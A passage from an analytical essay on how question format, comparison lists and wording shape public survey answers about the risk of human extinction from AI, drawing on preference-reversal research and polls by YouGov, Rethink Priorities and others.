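Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2001), in *Predictably Incoherent Judgments*, tested the idea on 1,035 people eligible for jury service in Travis County, Texas. Each person first judged one legal case and one public cause in isolation. They then saw a second case and a second cause, each of a different kind from the first, compared each with the earlier one, and judged the new ones too. One legal case involved a physical injury, such as a child harmed when a safety cap failed, and the other a financial loss, such as a company selling repainted cars as new. One cause concerned a threat to human health and the other a threat to the environment. A third of the participants answered on rating scales and the rest in dollars.

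The median punitive award for physical injuries was $1 million when people judged the case alone and $2.25 million when they compared it with a financial case. Awards for financial losses did not change significantly. Responses to health threats also rose when people compared them with environmental threats, while responses to environmental threats fell slightly or did not change. A general tendency to be harsher or more generous the second time can't explain this, since the financial and environmental items showed no such increase when they came second.

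The economics blog Conversable Economist (2018) reports one comparison summarised in Sunstein's *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018). Judging each cause alone, people expected more satisfaction from protecting dolphin breeding grounds than from detecting skin cancer in farm workers, but would pay about the same for each. Judging the two together, they expected much more satisfaction from detecting skin cancer and would pay much more for it.

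### Judging by category

Sunstein and colleagues attribute these shifts to what they call category-bound thinking. People say that an eagle is large and a cabin is small because, without being prompted, they compare the eagle with other birds and the cabin with other buildings. Judgements of harm work the same way. Cyanide fishing seems grave beside other environmental problems, while multiple myeloma in the elderly seems fairly ordinary beside other diseases. People only consider that harm to humans may matter more than harm to reefs when they see the two problems together.

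Something near the top of a minor category can therefore be rated higher than something near the bottom of a major one. In an experiment that Hsee and colleagues describe, students thought a friend more generous for giving them a $45 scarf than for giving them a $55 coat. The scarf came from a shop where scarves cost $5 to $50, and the coat from a shop where coats cost $50 to $500. By the same reasoning, AI could seem a "high risk" to someone thinking of technologies such as social media and self-driving cars, and a fairly low one to someone thinking of threats to civilisation.

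Max Bazerman, Ann Tenbrunsel and Kimberly Wade-Benzoni explain some reversals differently. They suggest that people follow what they want when they see one option, but what they think they should want when they compare options. In an earlier study by Bazerman and others, people imagined settling a dispute with a neighbour. When they compared two settlements, 75% preferred $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour over $500 each, but when they rated settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher. Hsee and colleagues reply that it is often hard to say in advance which feature people want and which they think they should want, and that the theory does not explain why information about distortion abolished the reversal for CD players.

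This alternative would still matter for AI. A respondent might worry a lot about rogue AI but believe that a sensible person puts nuclear war first, and a list that includes both could prompt them to give the respectable answer. In that case, concern about AI should fall in joint evaluation, whatever people had been comparing it with before. If category-bound thinking is responsible, concern could rise or fall.

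### What should happen to answers about AI

Suppose a woman believes that AI has a 2% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. When a pollster asks her how dangerous AI is, she thinks of smartphones, drones and self-driving cars, none of which she expects to cause extinction, and answers "extremely dangerous". If the pollster had also listed nuclear war, which she gives a 10% chance of causing extinction, and a pandemic, which she gives 5%, she would have called AI "somewhat dangerous".

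Suppose a man also puts the chance at 2%, but has just watched a documentary about the Cuban missile crisis. When the pollster asks him about AI alone, he compares it with nuclear war and answers "slightly dangerous". If the pollster had asked him about AI in a list with asteroids and supervolcanoes, he would have answered "extremely dangerous", because he thinks the chance of extinction from either of those is far below 1%. Seeing AI listed with other hazards would have lowered her rating and raised his, without changing either person's estimate of the probability. A survey that averaged their answers could find no effect of comparison.

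The wording of the question should affect how often each of these happens. "How dangerous is AI?" leaves people free to think of other technologies, but a question about AI causing human extinction already suggests the category of extinction risks. Adding nuclear war and pandemics to the second question gives people less new information, so it should change their answers less. Even a survey about AI alone is seldom purely separate evaluation, since respondents may remember other hazards from the news or from an earlier question. For this reason, Hsee and colleagues treat joint and separate evaluation as ends of a continuum.

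Like the results from Fox and Tversky's bets, the Texas results suggest that any drop in AI's rank could come mostly from higher ratings for the other hazards. Results for longer lists are harder to predict from studies of pairs, because *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017) found that adding even a third option changed the reversal.

At first sight, numerical probabilities should change much less than verbal ratings between separate and joint evaluation. Someone can call an eagle large and a cabin small without contradiction, but should not estimate that the eagle is longer in metres. Likewise, "very likely" can mean one thing for a technology and another for a world war, whereas 2% means the same probability for both.

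The Texas results count against this prediction, because dollar answers shifted much as ratings did, and a dollar is as fixed a unit as a metre. A possible reason is that dollar answers to such questions express attitudes, as Kahneman and colleagues argue. No fact determines the right punitive award, so a juror has little to go on besides the strength of their outrage. There is a fact about how likely extinction is, though, even if nobody can check it, and people who try to estimate it should be less easily swayed by what else is on the page. But a respondent who thinks "I'm pretty worried, so call it 20%" is using percentages the way jurors use dollars. If putting AI in a list shifted stated probabilities as much as ratings, that would be some evidence that many of the percentages expressed worry.

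Small shifts in numbers would also be harder to detect. Sunstein and colleagues describe a "translation problem": people who agree on how severely to punish a company can disagree wildly about the dollars. Their formula for an award is

award = outrageousness of the behaviour × severity of the harm × translation factor

where the translation factor is each juror's own rate for turning a wish to punish into money. Mock juries that had deliberated on the same case sometimes differed by a factor of 100 or more. If people turn worry into percentages in an equally personal way, two groups could differ in their median estimate of AI risk merely because of who was in them. A survey would need large groups, or repeated answers from the same people, to rule that out.

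### Is joint evaluation the better guide?

Some of the best evidence for joint evaluation comes from cases where separate evaluation leads to a plainly worse answer. In Hsee's (1998) experiments, people who each saw only one set of dinnerware valued a set of 24 intact pieces more highly than a set with those 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who each saw only one serving of ice cream valued 7 ounces overflowing a small cup more highly than 8 ounces in a large cup that wasn't full. Both preferences reversed when people saw the options together. Someone who gives nuclear war a 5% chance of ending humanity and AI a 1% chance, but calls AI the graver threat because 1% is high for a technology, has arguably made the same kind of mistake. Comparing the two risks directly would give that person a chance to notice it.

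Hsee and colleagues also cite a study by Frisch and Jones, who asked people about one decision that had turned out very well and one that had turned out very badly. The largest difference between the two was whether people had considered alternatives before deciding. This evidence is fairly weak, because people may remember a failed decision as more careless than it was.

Sunstein replies that more information does not guarantee better judgement. Joint evaluation can give too much weight to whatever is easy to compare. For example, the dictionary with 20,000 entries may usually be worse, because it is heavier and finding a word takes longer (Marginal Revolution's post on Sunstein's article, 2018). Hsee and colleagues make a similar point about loudspeakers. In the shop, a buyer can hear that an ugly pair sounds slightly better than a handsome pair. At home, with nothing to compare them with,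 the buyer no longer notices the better sound but sees the ugly speakers every day.

The loudspeaker example does not apply well to extinction risk. It works because the buyer compares loudspeakers when choosing one but then lives with that one on its own. The accuracy of a probability estimate doesn't depend on whether the estimator later thinks about other hazards. The more general worry, that a list exaggerates the differences it makes visible, does apply. Beside nuclear weapons and pandemics, AI stands out because it has not caused a disaster like Hiroshima or the 1918 influenza. That difference is real, but past deaths are weak evidence of the chance that a new technology will cause extinction. If the list instead contained only asteroids and volcanoes, the most visible difference might be that AI systems can plan, which would make AI look worse.

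Whoever writes the list therefore has some control over the answer. Sunstein and colleagues considered showing juries cases from other categories but rejected the idea, partly because any small selection would be arbitrary and partly because it would be easy to pick a category that drove awards up or down. They preferred to give more power to judges, who have seen many kinds of case, but added that judges would have to make the comparisons explicitly, since they fall into category-bound thinking too. Specialists in catastrophic risk are in a similar position, because they know about more hazards than most people do but may not think about the others when someone asks them about AI.

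The case for joint evaluation is also weaker for AI surveys than for the CD experiment. Hsee gave students the actual range of distortion on the market, but a person who judges AI against nuclear war has to guess how risky nuclear war is. If that person believes nuclear war has a 30% chance of ending humanity and the true figure is 1%, a reasonable estimate for AI could seem too low by comparison, and raising it would make the estimate less accurate.

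Sunstein concludes that neither mode is reliable and that the better one depends on the goal. Joint evaluation is better suited to dividing a budget among hazards, because spending more on one means spending less on another. Its main advantage is consistency when the goal is to estimate how likely AI is to cause extinction. Sunstein and colleagues regard incoherent punishments as a form of injustice, but they grant that a coherent system can still be bad. Similarly, a person could rank nine hazards sensibly and still overestimate the probability of each tenfold.

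## What the public says about AI alone and in a list of threats

Researchers could easily test whether comparison changes what people believe about AI by randomly assigning respondents to judge the risk of extinction from AI either alone or beside nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, so the evidence comes mostly from opinion polls, which differ in wording, date and sample as well as in whether they mention other hazards.

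Some researchers have tested whether attention to one danger from AI reduces concern about another. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* describes three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Drawing people's attention to extinction did not divert it from present harms such as biased systems. This is evidence against the theory that people have a fixed amount of worry. It is weaker evidence about whether worry about AI competes with worry about nuclear war, because someone alarmed by one story about AI may become warier of AI in general.

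### Two polls in one month

In April 2023, YouGov nearly made the comparison by accident. It first asked 20,810 American adults three questions about AI. The last asked how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The previous question had mentioned fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have alarmed people. After feedback on social media and in the press, YouGov ran a second poll, of 1,000 adult citizens, without that problem.

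The second poll asked about AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction. Respondents first said how likely humanity was to end within periods ranging from ten years to a million, and how concerned they were about that in general. They then judged how likely AI was to end humanity, and those who didn't call it impossible said how concerned they were about it. The result was again 46%.

Putting AI in a list appeared to make no difference. The second poll had a margin of error of about 3 points, so it could have missed a small effect but not one of 10 points. But YouGov changed several things at once, and their effects could have cancelled out. For example, removing the alarming phrase might have lowered concern while adding the other hazards raised it.

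There is some evidence that the phrase mattered little. In the second poll, YouGov randomly gave people one of three wordings of a question about pausing AI development. Support for a pause was 61% among those who read about "profound risks" and 57% among those who read a bare question, a gap that chance could easily produce in groups of about 330. But supporting a pause is different from being concerned about extinction, so some cancelling is still possible. The pause question also shows that a pollster could easily run the missing experiment.

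If the list really had no effect, that would fit the expectation that people asked about human extinction already think of other extinction risks. Another result from the second poll suggests that naming a cause affects answers more than listing other causes beside it. When YouGov asked about the end of the human race without naming a cause, only 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later in the same questionnaire, 66% were that concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race. So at least 23% of Americans expressed concern about extinction by nuclear weapons but not about extinction when no cause was named.

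YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event more likely than a more general one that includes it. Some respondents may also have become more concerned as they went through the questionnaire. Either way, a poll about AI alone also names a cause, so it could raise concern about AI about as much as a list does.

The poll also bears on the comparative ignorance hypothesis. Among people who never used AI tools, 37% were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 63% of those who used them somewhat or very often. The two groups hardly differed on nuclear weapons (69% and 70%). We would expect this pattern if people who feel ignorant about AI hesitate to call it a threat. But concern about AI also differed by age (60% of adults under 30 and 30% of those aged 65 or over), while concern about nuclear weapons didn't. Perhaps younger people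 both use AI more and worry about it more, for reasons unrelated to how much they know.

### Choosing and recalling

The figures for AI are much lower when people have to choose or recall causes. YouGov asks people to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction from a list. In 2023, 17% of Britons picked AI (YouGov, *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial intelligence ...*, 2023). In the American poll of August 2025, which put the list before the questions about AI, 16% did (YouGov, 2025).

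When YouGov (2025) repeated the question in late September, 12% of Americans picked AI, down 4 points. That is about the largest drop that chance would normally produce between two polls of this size. The list came after ten questions about God, the Rapture and the end of the world, but these had no obvious effect on the answers, and even "a religious apocalypse" gained only 2 points. In several Western countries, YouGov found that 9% to 16% picked AI and 53% to 65% picked nuclear war.

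Rethink Priorities (2023), a think tank, surveyed 2,444 Americans in April 2023 and let them choose only one cause as the most likely to lead to extinction. It estimated that 4% of the population would choose AI, the lowest share among five specific causes. Nuclear war had the highest, at 42%.

Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, gave 1,452 British adults no list and asked them to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked its work. They estimated that 9% of the population would mention AI, about as many as would mention natural disasters such as earthquakes. The table shows these results beside the ratings from YouGov's second poll in 2023.

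| What people did | Where and when | AI | Nuclear war | Climate change | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated concern about each cause | US, April 2023 | 46% | 66% | 52% | 53% |
| Picked up to three from a list | Britain, 2023 | 17% | 55% | 38% | 29% |
| Picked up to three from a list | US, August 2025 | 16% | 55% | 34% | 26% |
| Picked up to three from a list | US, September 2025 | 12% | 51% | 35% | 26% |
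| Picked the single likeliest | US, April 2023 | 4% | 42% | 27% | 8% |
| Wrote down three, with no list | Britain, 2024 | 9% | 42% | 58% | 37% |

In all six surveys, fewer people chose or expressed concern about AI than any of the other three hazards. But the rows measure different things. For example, the pandemic figure fell to 8% when people could pick only one cause, probably because many who take pandemics seriously put something else first.

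Elsey and Moss point out that nearly all of their respondents named three causes, while YouGov's picked about two on average. This should make their figures higher than YouGov's, as they are for climate change and pandemics. (Their figure for nuclear war is lower, perhaps because answers that said only "war" were put in a separate category.) Yet the share of people who named AI without a list was about half the share who picked it from one. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI until they see it listed, or may think of it but fear looking silly if they write it down.

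Another question in Rethink Priorities' American survey slightly supports the second explanation. About 9% of the population thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years. Respondents' guesses at this share averaged 18%, with a median of 13%. People may have been attributing to others a belief they held but would not admit to, though they may also just be bad at guessing such percentages. The first explanation has support too. YouGov found that when Britons think about AI, only 17% think first of its apocalyptic potential, while 52% think first of everyday effects, such as those on jobs.

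### How the same beliefs give different figures

The gap between the two kinds of question remains even when the same company runs both polls only weeks apart. In October 2025, soon after 12% of Americans had picked AI from the list, YouGov surveyed 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. Of these, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

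Both results could accurately reflect the same beliefs. A hundred people might all give nuclear war a 30% chance of ending humanity by 2100, climate change 20%, pandemics 18% and AI 15%. A pollster who asked them for a percentage for AI would get a median of 15%. If they called anything above 10% "somewhat likely", a second pollster would find that they all think extinction from AI is at least somewhat likely. A third, who asked them to pick the three most likely causes from a list, would find that none of them chose AI.

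If all four probabilities were a tenth as large, the third pollster would get the same result, even though these people would think extinction from AI is only 1.5% likely. The second pollster would find that nobody thinks it even somewhat likely.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of such risks, counts people as aware of the extinction risk from AI if they include AI in an unprompted top three. A reader objected that people might know about the risk but consider others likelier, and that people who rank AI the same could assign it very different probabilities. The survey's author agreed but doubted that either point had much effect on the results, arguing that people very rarely have three other serious concerns about extinction. The 2023 YouGov poll makes that claim doubtful, because four of its nine causes each concerned more than half of Americans, and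 all four came ahead of AI.

Letting people choose only one cause hides even more, because AI would get 0% even if everybody considered it the second most likely cause of extinction. Rethink Priorities' researchers noted that AI might rank much higher if people rated every cause and the causes were then ranked by rating. YouGov's ratings partly support this. AI came fifth of nine for concern, ahead of asteroids, but only seventh for likelihood.

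The limit of three picks does not seem to explain most of the gap, because many people left out AI even though they had picks left. In the August 2025 poll, the percentages for all the causes add up to 208%, and 10% of respondents answered "don't know". The other 90% therefore made about 2.3 picks each on average, and at least a third of them must have made fewer than three.

When Russia invaded Ukraine in early 2022, the share of Britons who picked nuclear war rose by 18 points, but YouGov reports that the figures for all other causes stayed about the same. This also suggests that the limit wasn't making people leave causes out. If it had been, some of the other figures should have fallen. The phrase "most likely" probably matters more than the limit. A person who gives nuclear war a 30% chance and AI 15% may pick only nuclear war, and that would correctly answer the question.

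Even so, competition between causes may affect which groups appear most worried about AI. In August 2025, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats picked AI. Democrats were far more likely to pick climate change (56% against 12%), and so had fewer picks left. Rethink Priorities found a similar pattern in 2023, estimating that 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats would name AI as the most likely cause. In Britain, voters for the right-wing party Reform UK seemed the most likely to mention AI, which surprised Elsey and Moss because AI was not in Reform's manifesto. They suggest that these voters mentioned climate change less often and so had room to mention a less obvious risk. Each of these differences is small enough to need caution, but all three are in the same direction.

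When people rate AI alone, Democrats now appear more worried than Republicans, whereas the list results suggest the opposite. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* (September 2026), 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

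Part of this reversal may reflect a real change of opinion in the year between the polls. Liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned in 2023, at 42% and 45%. But age differences look much the same in both formats. Adults under 30 were twice as likely as those aged 65 or over to be concerned about AI in 2023, and about twice as likely to pick it from the list in 2025 (21% against 11%).

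### Percentages and time horizons

Changing the period a question covers can also make it look as if beliefs have changed. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,407 Americans for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was about 15% and the mean 26%. The researchers estimated that 13% of the population would answer exactly zero. Yet they reported that 66% had called extinction from AI "not at all likely" in their April survey, which used a verbal scale.

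The April survey asked about the next 10 and 50 years, not the roughly 77 years left until 2100, so the difference in results does not show that Americans became much more pessimistic in six weeks. The 66% probably comes from the 10-year question, on which only 9% thought extinction at least moderately likely, compared with 22% on the 50-year question.

Suppose someone gives AI a 15% chance of causing extinction within 77 years and thinks the risk is the same every year. The chance that humanity survives AI for the whole period is 0.85, so the chance of extinction within ten years is

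1 − 0.85^(10/77) ≈ 2%

and within 50 years it is about 10%. A person could easily call a 2% chance "not at all likely" in April and write 15% for the longer period in June. Most people surely don't make this calculation, and many would expect the risk to grow as AI improves, which would make the ten-year figure smaller still. The two surveys also used different answer scales, which can affect results in their own right.

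The percentages themselves may be unreliable. The Existential Risk Observatory also asked people for the probability of extinction, and its report's author says that many would write down a number, sometimes a high one, even if they saw no such risk from AI. Rethink Priorities likewise warns that its respondents may not have understood exactly what different probabilities imply, and expects that their answers could depend heavily on how researchers asked the question.

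The 15% is also hard to interpret because respondents did not give percentages for other threats, such as nuclear war or a pandemic, to show how AI would have ranked. Rethink Priorities suggested asking about a range of threats in future research. If people gave high percentages for all of them, the 15% would reflect how they use percentages more than what they think of AI.

Results from questions about AI alone can differ from one another as much as they differ from results of questions that use a list. In the Yahoo News survey, 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. Seven months later, in the poll that Jain reports, 27% of registered voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Some respondents may think AI could "destroy humanity" by wrecking civilisation without killing everyone, and registered voters differ from adults in general. Neither question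 asked people to compare AI with another hazard, yet the results differ by 26 points. Anyone who compares one poll about AI alone with one that uses a list could mistake a gap of that size for an effect of the list.

### What "concerned" measures

Rethink Priorities criticised YouGov's question about concern because people could interpret it in at least three ways. They might report how likely they thought extinction was, how bad it would be, how anxious they felt about it, or a combination of all three. The think tank therefore asked about likelihood and worry separately in its April survey. It estimated that 28% of American adults worried at least a fair amount in their daily lives about negative effects of AI, while 72% worried a little or not at all. Those effects ranged from job losses to extinction, so even fewer people can have worried that much about extinction in particular.

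The survey also found that people who expected AI to do more harm than good were the most likely to worry. Expecting extinction within 50 years was less strongly associated with worry. The researchers suggest that people can imagine losing a job more easily than the end of humanity, and may feel they can do more about job loss. Another possible explanation is that the question about harm and good captured every kind of complaint about AI.

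People may be concerned about extinction even if they think it improbable, because it would be so bad. That does not as easily explain why AI came fifth for concern but seventh for likelihood, since all nine causes would end in extinction. People may find some causes more frightening than others that are equally likely, as research on dread would suggest. They may also be more concerned about dangers they think someone could prevent. Either could lead people to rank AI above an asteroid impact for concern, even if nobody thought AI was more likely to cause extinction.

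News reports often ignore these distinctions. In September 2026, Politico released a poll of 2,064 American adults. Express News' Urdu report, *63% of Americans Think AI Could End Humanity* (2026), gives the main result in its title. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) says about two-thirds of respondents warned of a "moderate risk". Landymore (2026) covers the same poll in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. People who see a moderate risk could be terrified, but they could also worry very little day to day, and Rethink Priorities found very little daily worry in 2023.

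### Has AI moved up the list?

Overall concern about extinction from AI hardly changed over three years in YouGov's American polls. It was 46% in April 2023 and 45% in a poll that ended on April 2, 2026, which asked about AI alone (YouGov, 2026). Before the extinction question, people in the 2026 poll had answered many others about AI, including one about harmful weapons, but none of the published questions asked about nuclear war, pandemics or climate change.

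Results from September 2026, however, suggest that more people now see AI as a threat to humanity. They include the rise in concern among liberals, the Politico poll and the 73% in Quinnipiac University's poll at the end of the month. These results came during a wave of warnings from within the industry. SmarterArticles reports that on September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. But only the YouGov figures compare answers to a similar question over time, and they show no increase among conservatives.

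The share of people who pick AI from lists of threats has risen over a longer period, but unevenly. In Britain, 5% picked it as a cause of extinction in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI famous. AI was the only cause to gain in the last 15 months of that period. But Britons were no more likely in 2023 than the year before to expect an extinction event in their lifetime. AI may have replaced other causes in their minds, or they may have begun to take it seriously as a cause of extinction in the distant future.

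The share of people who name AI without being prompted has risen more steadily. The Existential Risk Observatory found that 7% of Americans included AI in their top three in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in its latest survey. Each survey had about 300 participants, so the smaller increases are uncertain, but chance is very unlikely to explain a rise from 7% to 24%. The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, and they may hear more about AI than most Americans do. The Observatory calls its method rough, notes that some participants didn't take the questions seriously, and puts more weight on the trend than on the 24%.

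YouGov does not appear to have published a 2026 result for its list question. In the last American poll, in September 2025, AI ranked seventh of eleven things that might end humanity, behind asteroids, volcanoes and a religious apocalypse, although the differences among the causes near it were small. The warnings of September 2026 may have raised AI's rank, or may have left it unchanged if the people they alarmed still think nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic are more likely to end humanity.

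## Judging how important a risk is, not how likely

Even people who agree on how likely AI is to end humanity can disagree about how much the world should do to prevent it. The best-known statement comparing AI with older hazards, the *Statement on AI Risk*, is about what to do. Published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, it called on the world to treat reducing the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", and gave pandemics and nuclear war as examples. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center wanted to make it easier for experts to voice such concerns, and to show how many of them did. It helps that purpose if people can sign for different reasons, but the same flexibility makes answers to a survey question hard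 to interpret.

Someone who agrees with the statement may believe that AI could cause extinction, that the world should give high priority to preventing it, or that the danger is about as large as that from pandemics or nuclear war. The second belief is explicit in the wording, the first is presupposed, and the third is only suggested.

How likely people think a risk is need not match the priority they give it. Suppose a woman gives nuclear war a 5% chance of ending humanity this century and AI a 0.5% chance. She thinks an extra billion dollars would remove a fifth of the risk from AI, because few people work on it, but only a fiftieth of the risk from nuclear war. Spent on either, the money would lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. She can consistently give the two equal priority while thinking nuclear war ten times as likely to end humanity. A man who gives AI a 20%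 chance but believes nobody can prevent the disaster might reject the statement, although his estimate is forty times hers.

"Alongside" is vague too. Rethink Priorities suggests that people could take it to mean that AI is as important as the other risks, that it is in roughly the same class, or merely that it belongs somewhere in the world's portfolio of risks. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) encouraged the stronger readings. Its headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", and the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, called for the same level of effort as the world had devoted to nuclear risks, though a person could sign the statement itself without accepting either claim.

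### Surveys that reused the sentence

Several groups have since asked people whether they agree with the statement. Days after it appeared, Jamie Elsey and David Moss put it to American adults for Rethink Priorities and reported the results in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (2023). In July, YouGov put it to American voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, which published the result in *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*. The polling company Deltapoll then used nearly the same wording in nine countries for the British government, and the results appear in the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* (2023). The other two surveys took place at Harvard University.

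| Who answered | When | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 2,407 American adults | June 2023 | 59% |
| 1,001 American voters | July 2023 | 70% |
| About 1,100 adults in each of nine countries | October 2023 | 40% (Germany) to 56% (South Korea) |
| 273 Harvard undergraduates | April 2024 | About 40% |
| 89 people at a Harvard event, before it began | March 2026 | 93% |
| The same 89 people afterwards | March 2026 | 96% |

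The United States was one of the nine countries, so American agreement in October 2023 was at most 56%, at least 14 points below the July figure. Opinion probably didn't change that much in three months. Voters differ from adults in general, and the pollsters may have offered different answer options or asked different questions beforehand. The British government's summary also quotes the sentence without the words "from AI". If respondents saw that version, some may have been agreeing that preventing extinction from any cause is important.

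People who don't agree with the statement may not disagree with it either. Germans agreed least, but no more than 13% of people in any of the nine countries disagreed, so at least 47% of Germans must have neither agreed nor disagreed. In the June survey, by contrast, 26% of Americans disagreed and 12% were neutral. Comparing agreement alone would greatly overstate Germans' opposition to the statement.

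Hirabayashi and Jain (2024), in *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI*, found agreement as low among Harvard undergraduates as in Germany. Age may explain part of this, since Elsey and Moss found the most disagreement among Americans aged 18 to 24, but probably not all of it, since they estimated that a majority agreed even in that group. The summary of the Harvard survey describes the students who agreed as believing that AI deserves "the same urgency" as pandemics and nuclear war, but a student could agree with the sentence without believing this.

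The 2026 event attracted a very different audience. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments and questions to Soares. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) analyses the answers of the 89 attendees, out of about 180, who completed surveys both before and after. Attendees chose to come to an event about a book with an alarming title, and only four of the 89 were undergraduates. The 93% is therefore weak evidence of what the general public thinks, or of whether Harvard students have changed their minds since 2024.

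The event is more useful for comparing priority with probability, because the same people answered questions about both. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer was in the 40–60% range before the event and the 60–80% range afterwards. Before the event, 43% put the chance below 40%, yet 93% agreed with the statement, so at least 36% must have done both.

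Once nearly everyone agrees that the risk should be a priority, the share who agree can't show a further rise in perceived danger. Someone whose estimate of the danger rises from 50% to 70% would probably have agreed already. The share who strongly agreed had room to grow, and it rose from 73% to 85%. But strong agreement could mean that a person thinks the danger is very likely, or that they are very sure a small chance of extinction deserves attention.

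In the June 2023 survey, too, agreement was high (59%) although respondents' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15%. Most respondents (68%) worried only a little, if at all, about AI's negative effects in their daily lives. People can want governments to guard against an unlikely disaster without thinking about it every day, as most do with the failure of a large dam.

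### Why people disagreed

To find out why some people reject the statement, Rethink Priorities asked a new sample of 1,101 Americans to explain their answers. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analyses the explanations of the 342 who disagreed (CAIS is the Center for AI Safety). They made up 31% of the sample, compared with 26% in the earlier survey, but the researchers did not weight this sample to match the population, so the higher figure does not necessarily mean that disagreement had grown.

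Among those who disagreed, the most common reason was that other priorities mattered more (36%). Some 23% said that AI would not cause extinction, and 22% said that it was not a threat yet. About 9% thought that humans would keep AI under control, and about 9% mentioned its benefits. Only 3% dismissed the idea as science fiction. Some people gave more than one reason.

Many objected to the comparison. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad." Such a person may still think AI is dangerous and want governments to act. Others said climate change was more urgent, although the statement does not mention it. This fits the evidence from joint and separate evaluation that people supply their own comparisons, so removing pandemics and nuclear war from the statement would not necessarily lead people to judge AI in isolation.

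The study may undercount people who reject the possibility of extinction from AI. In it, 23% of sceptics gave this as their reason for disagreeing with the statement, which is about 7% of the whole sample. In the June survey, 13% of Americans gave extinction from AI a probability of exactly zero. The samples differ, but as Moss pointed out in a discussion of the study, some people who reject the possibility may also have gone uncounted. They may have given a different reason for disagreeing, or agreed with the statement anyway, perhaps treating it as a general call for caution about AI.

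Younger people who disagreed were more likely than older ones to say that other priorities mattered more (43% versus 28%). If that is common among young Americans, it might help explain the low agreement at Harvard. The researchers found this difference in an exploratory comparison of groups, so it needs confirmation. They also warn that people may not know why they disagree and may invent a reason when asked.

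Researchers could test how much the comparison matters by giving half the respondents the full statement and the other half a version that ends at "global priority". Higher agreement with the short version would probably mean that the comparison puts people off, while lower agreement might mean that naming familiar disasters helps people see how serious the claim is. Rethink Priorities proposed testing messages in this way. A version that adds climate change would also be worth testing, since readers of the study disagreed about whether it would win support on the left or lose support on both sides.

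### Likely extinction, low priority

People can agree that AI should be a global priority without giving any other issue less priority. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts reviewed American surveys and found that most people agreed with the statement, but fewer than 1% considered AI the most important political issue. In Lakshya Jain's poll for the magazine *The Argument*, completed in June 2026, 27% thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues.

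AI looks much more important in another survey published that month. According to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* (2026), the research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. It came ahead of migration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry. The mixture of countries probably doesn't explain the gap between a third and 6%, because Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society. But "AI development" includes job losses and misuse as well as loss of control, so the survey doesn't show that a third of people rank extinction among their top concerns. A concern for the next five years also need not be a top political issue today.

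#### Too few places

The simplest explanation for the 6% is that the ranking had only two places. Voters who care about AI may care even more about prices and health care. In Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues' *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, among other problems, in a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five Western countries. A ranking with ten places might well include AI far more often.

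However, a limit on how many issues voters can pick should affect everyone, and people who expect AI to end humanity should be the most willing to use one of their picks on it. In Jain's poll, they were hardly more likely to do so than other voters. If voters ranked issues by expected deaths, hardly anyone who thought extinction likely would rank anything above AI. So the limit can explain the gap only if voters rank issues by something else, such as what they want politicians to deal with now.

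#### Later, or beyond anyone's control

Voters may think extinction is likely but distant. Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, argue that the danger stays theoretical for people who don't see AI affecting their own lives. Jain compares this with abortion. Polls showed that Americans opposed overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, but did not show how badly this would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue, which suggests that many don't yet see it as a pressing problem.

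Distance alone does not justify waiting, though. Suppose a voter gives AI a 60% chance of causing extinction within a century and thinks the risk is the same every year. The chance of extinction during one four-year presidential term is then

1 − 0.4^(4/100) ≈ 3.6%

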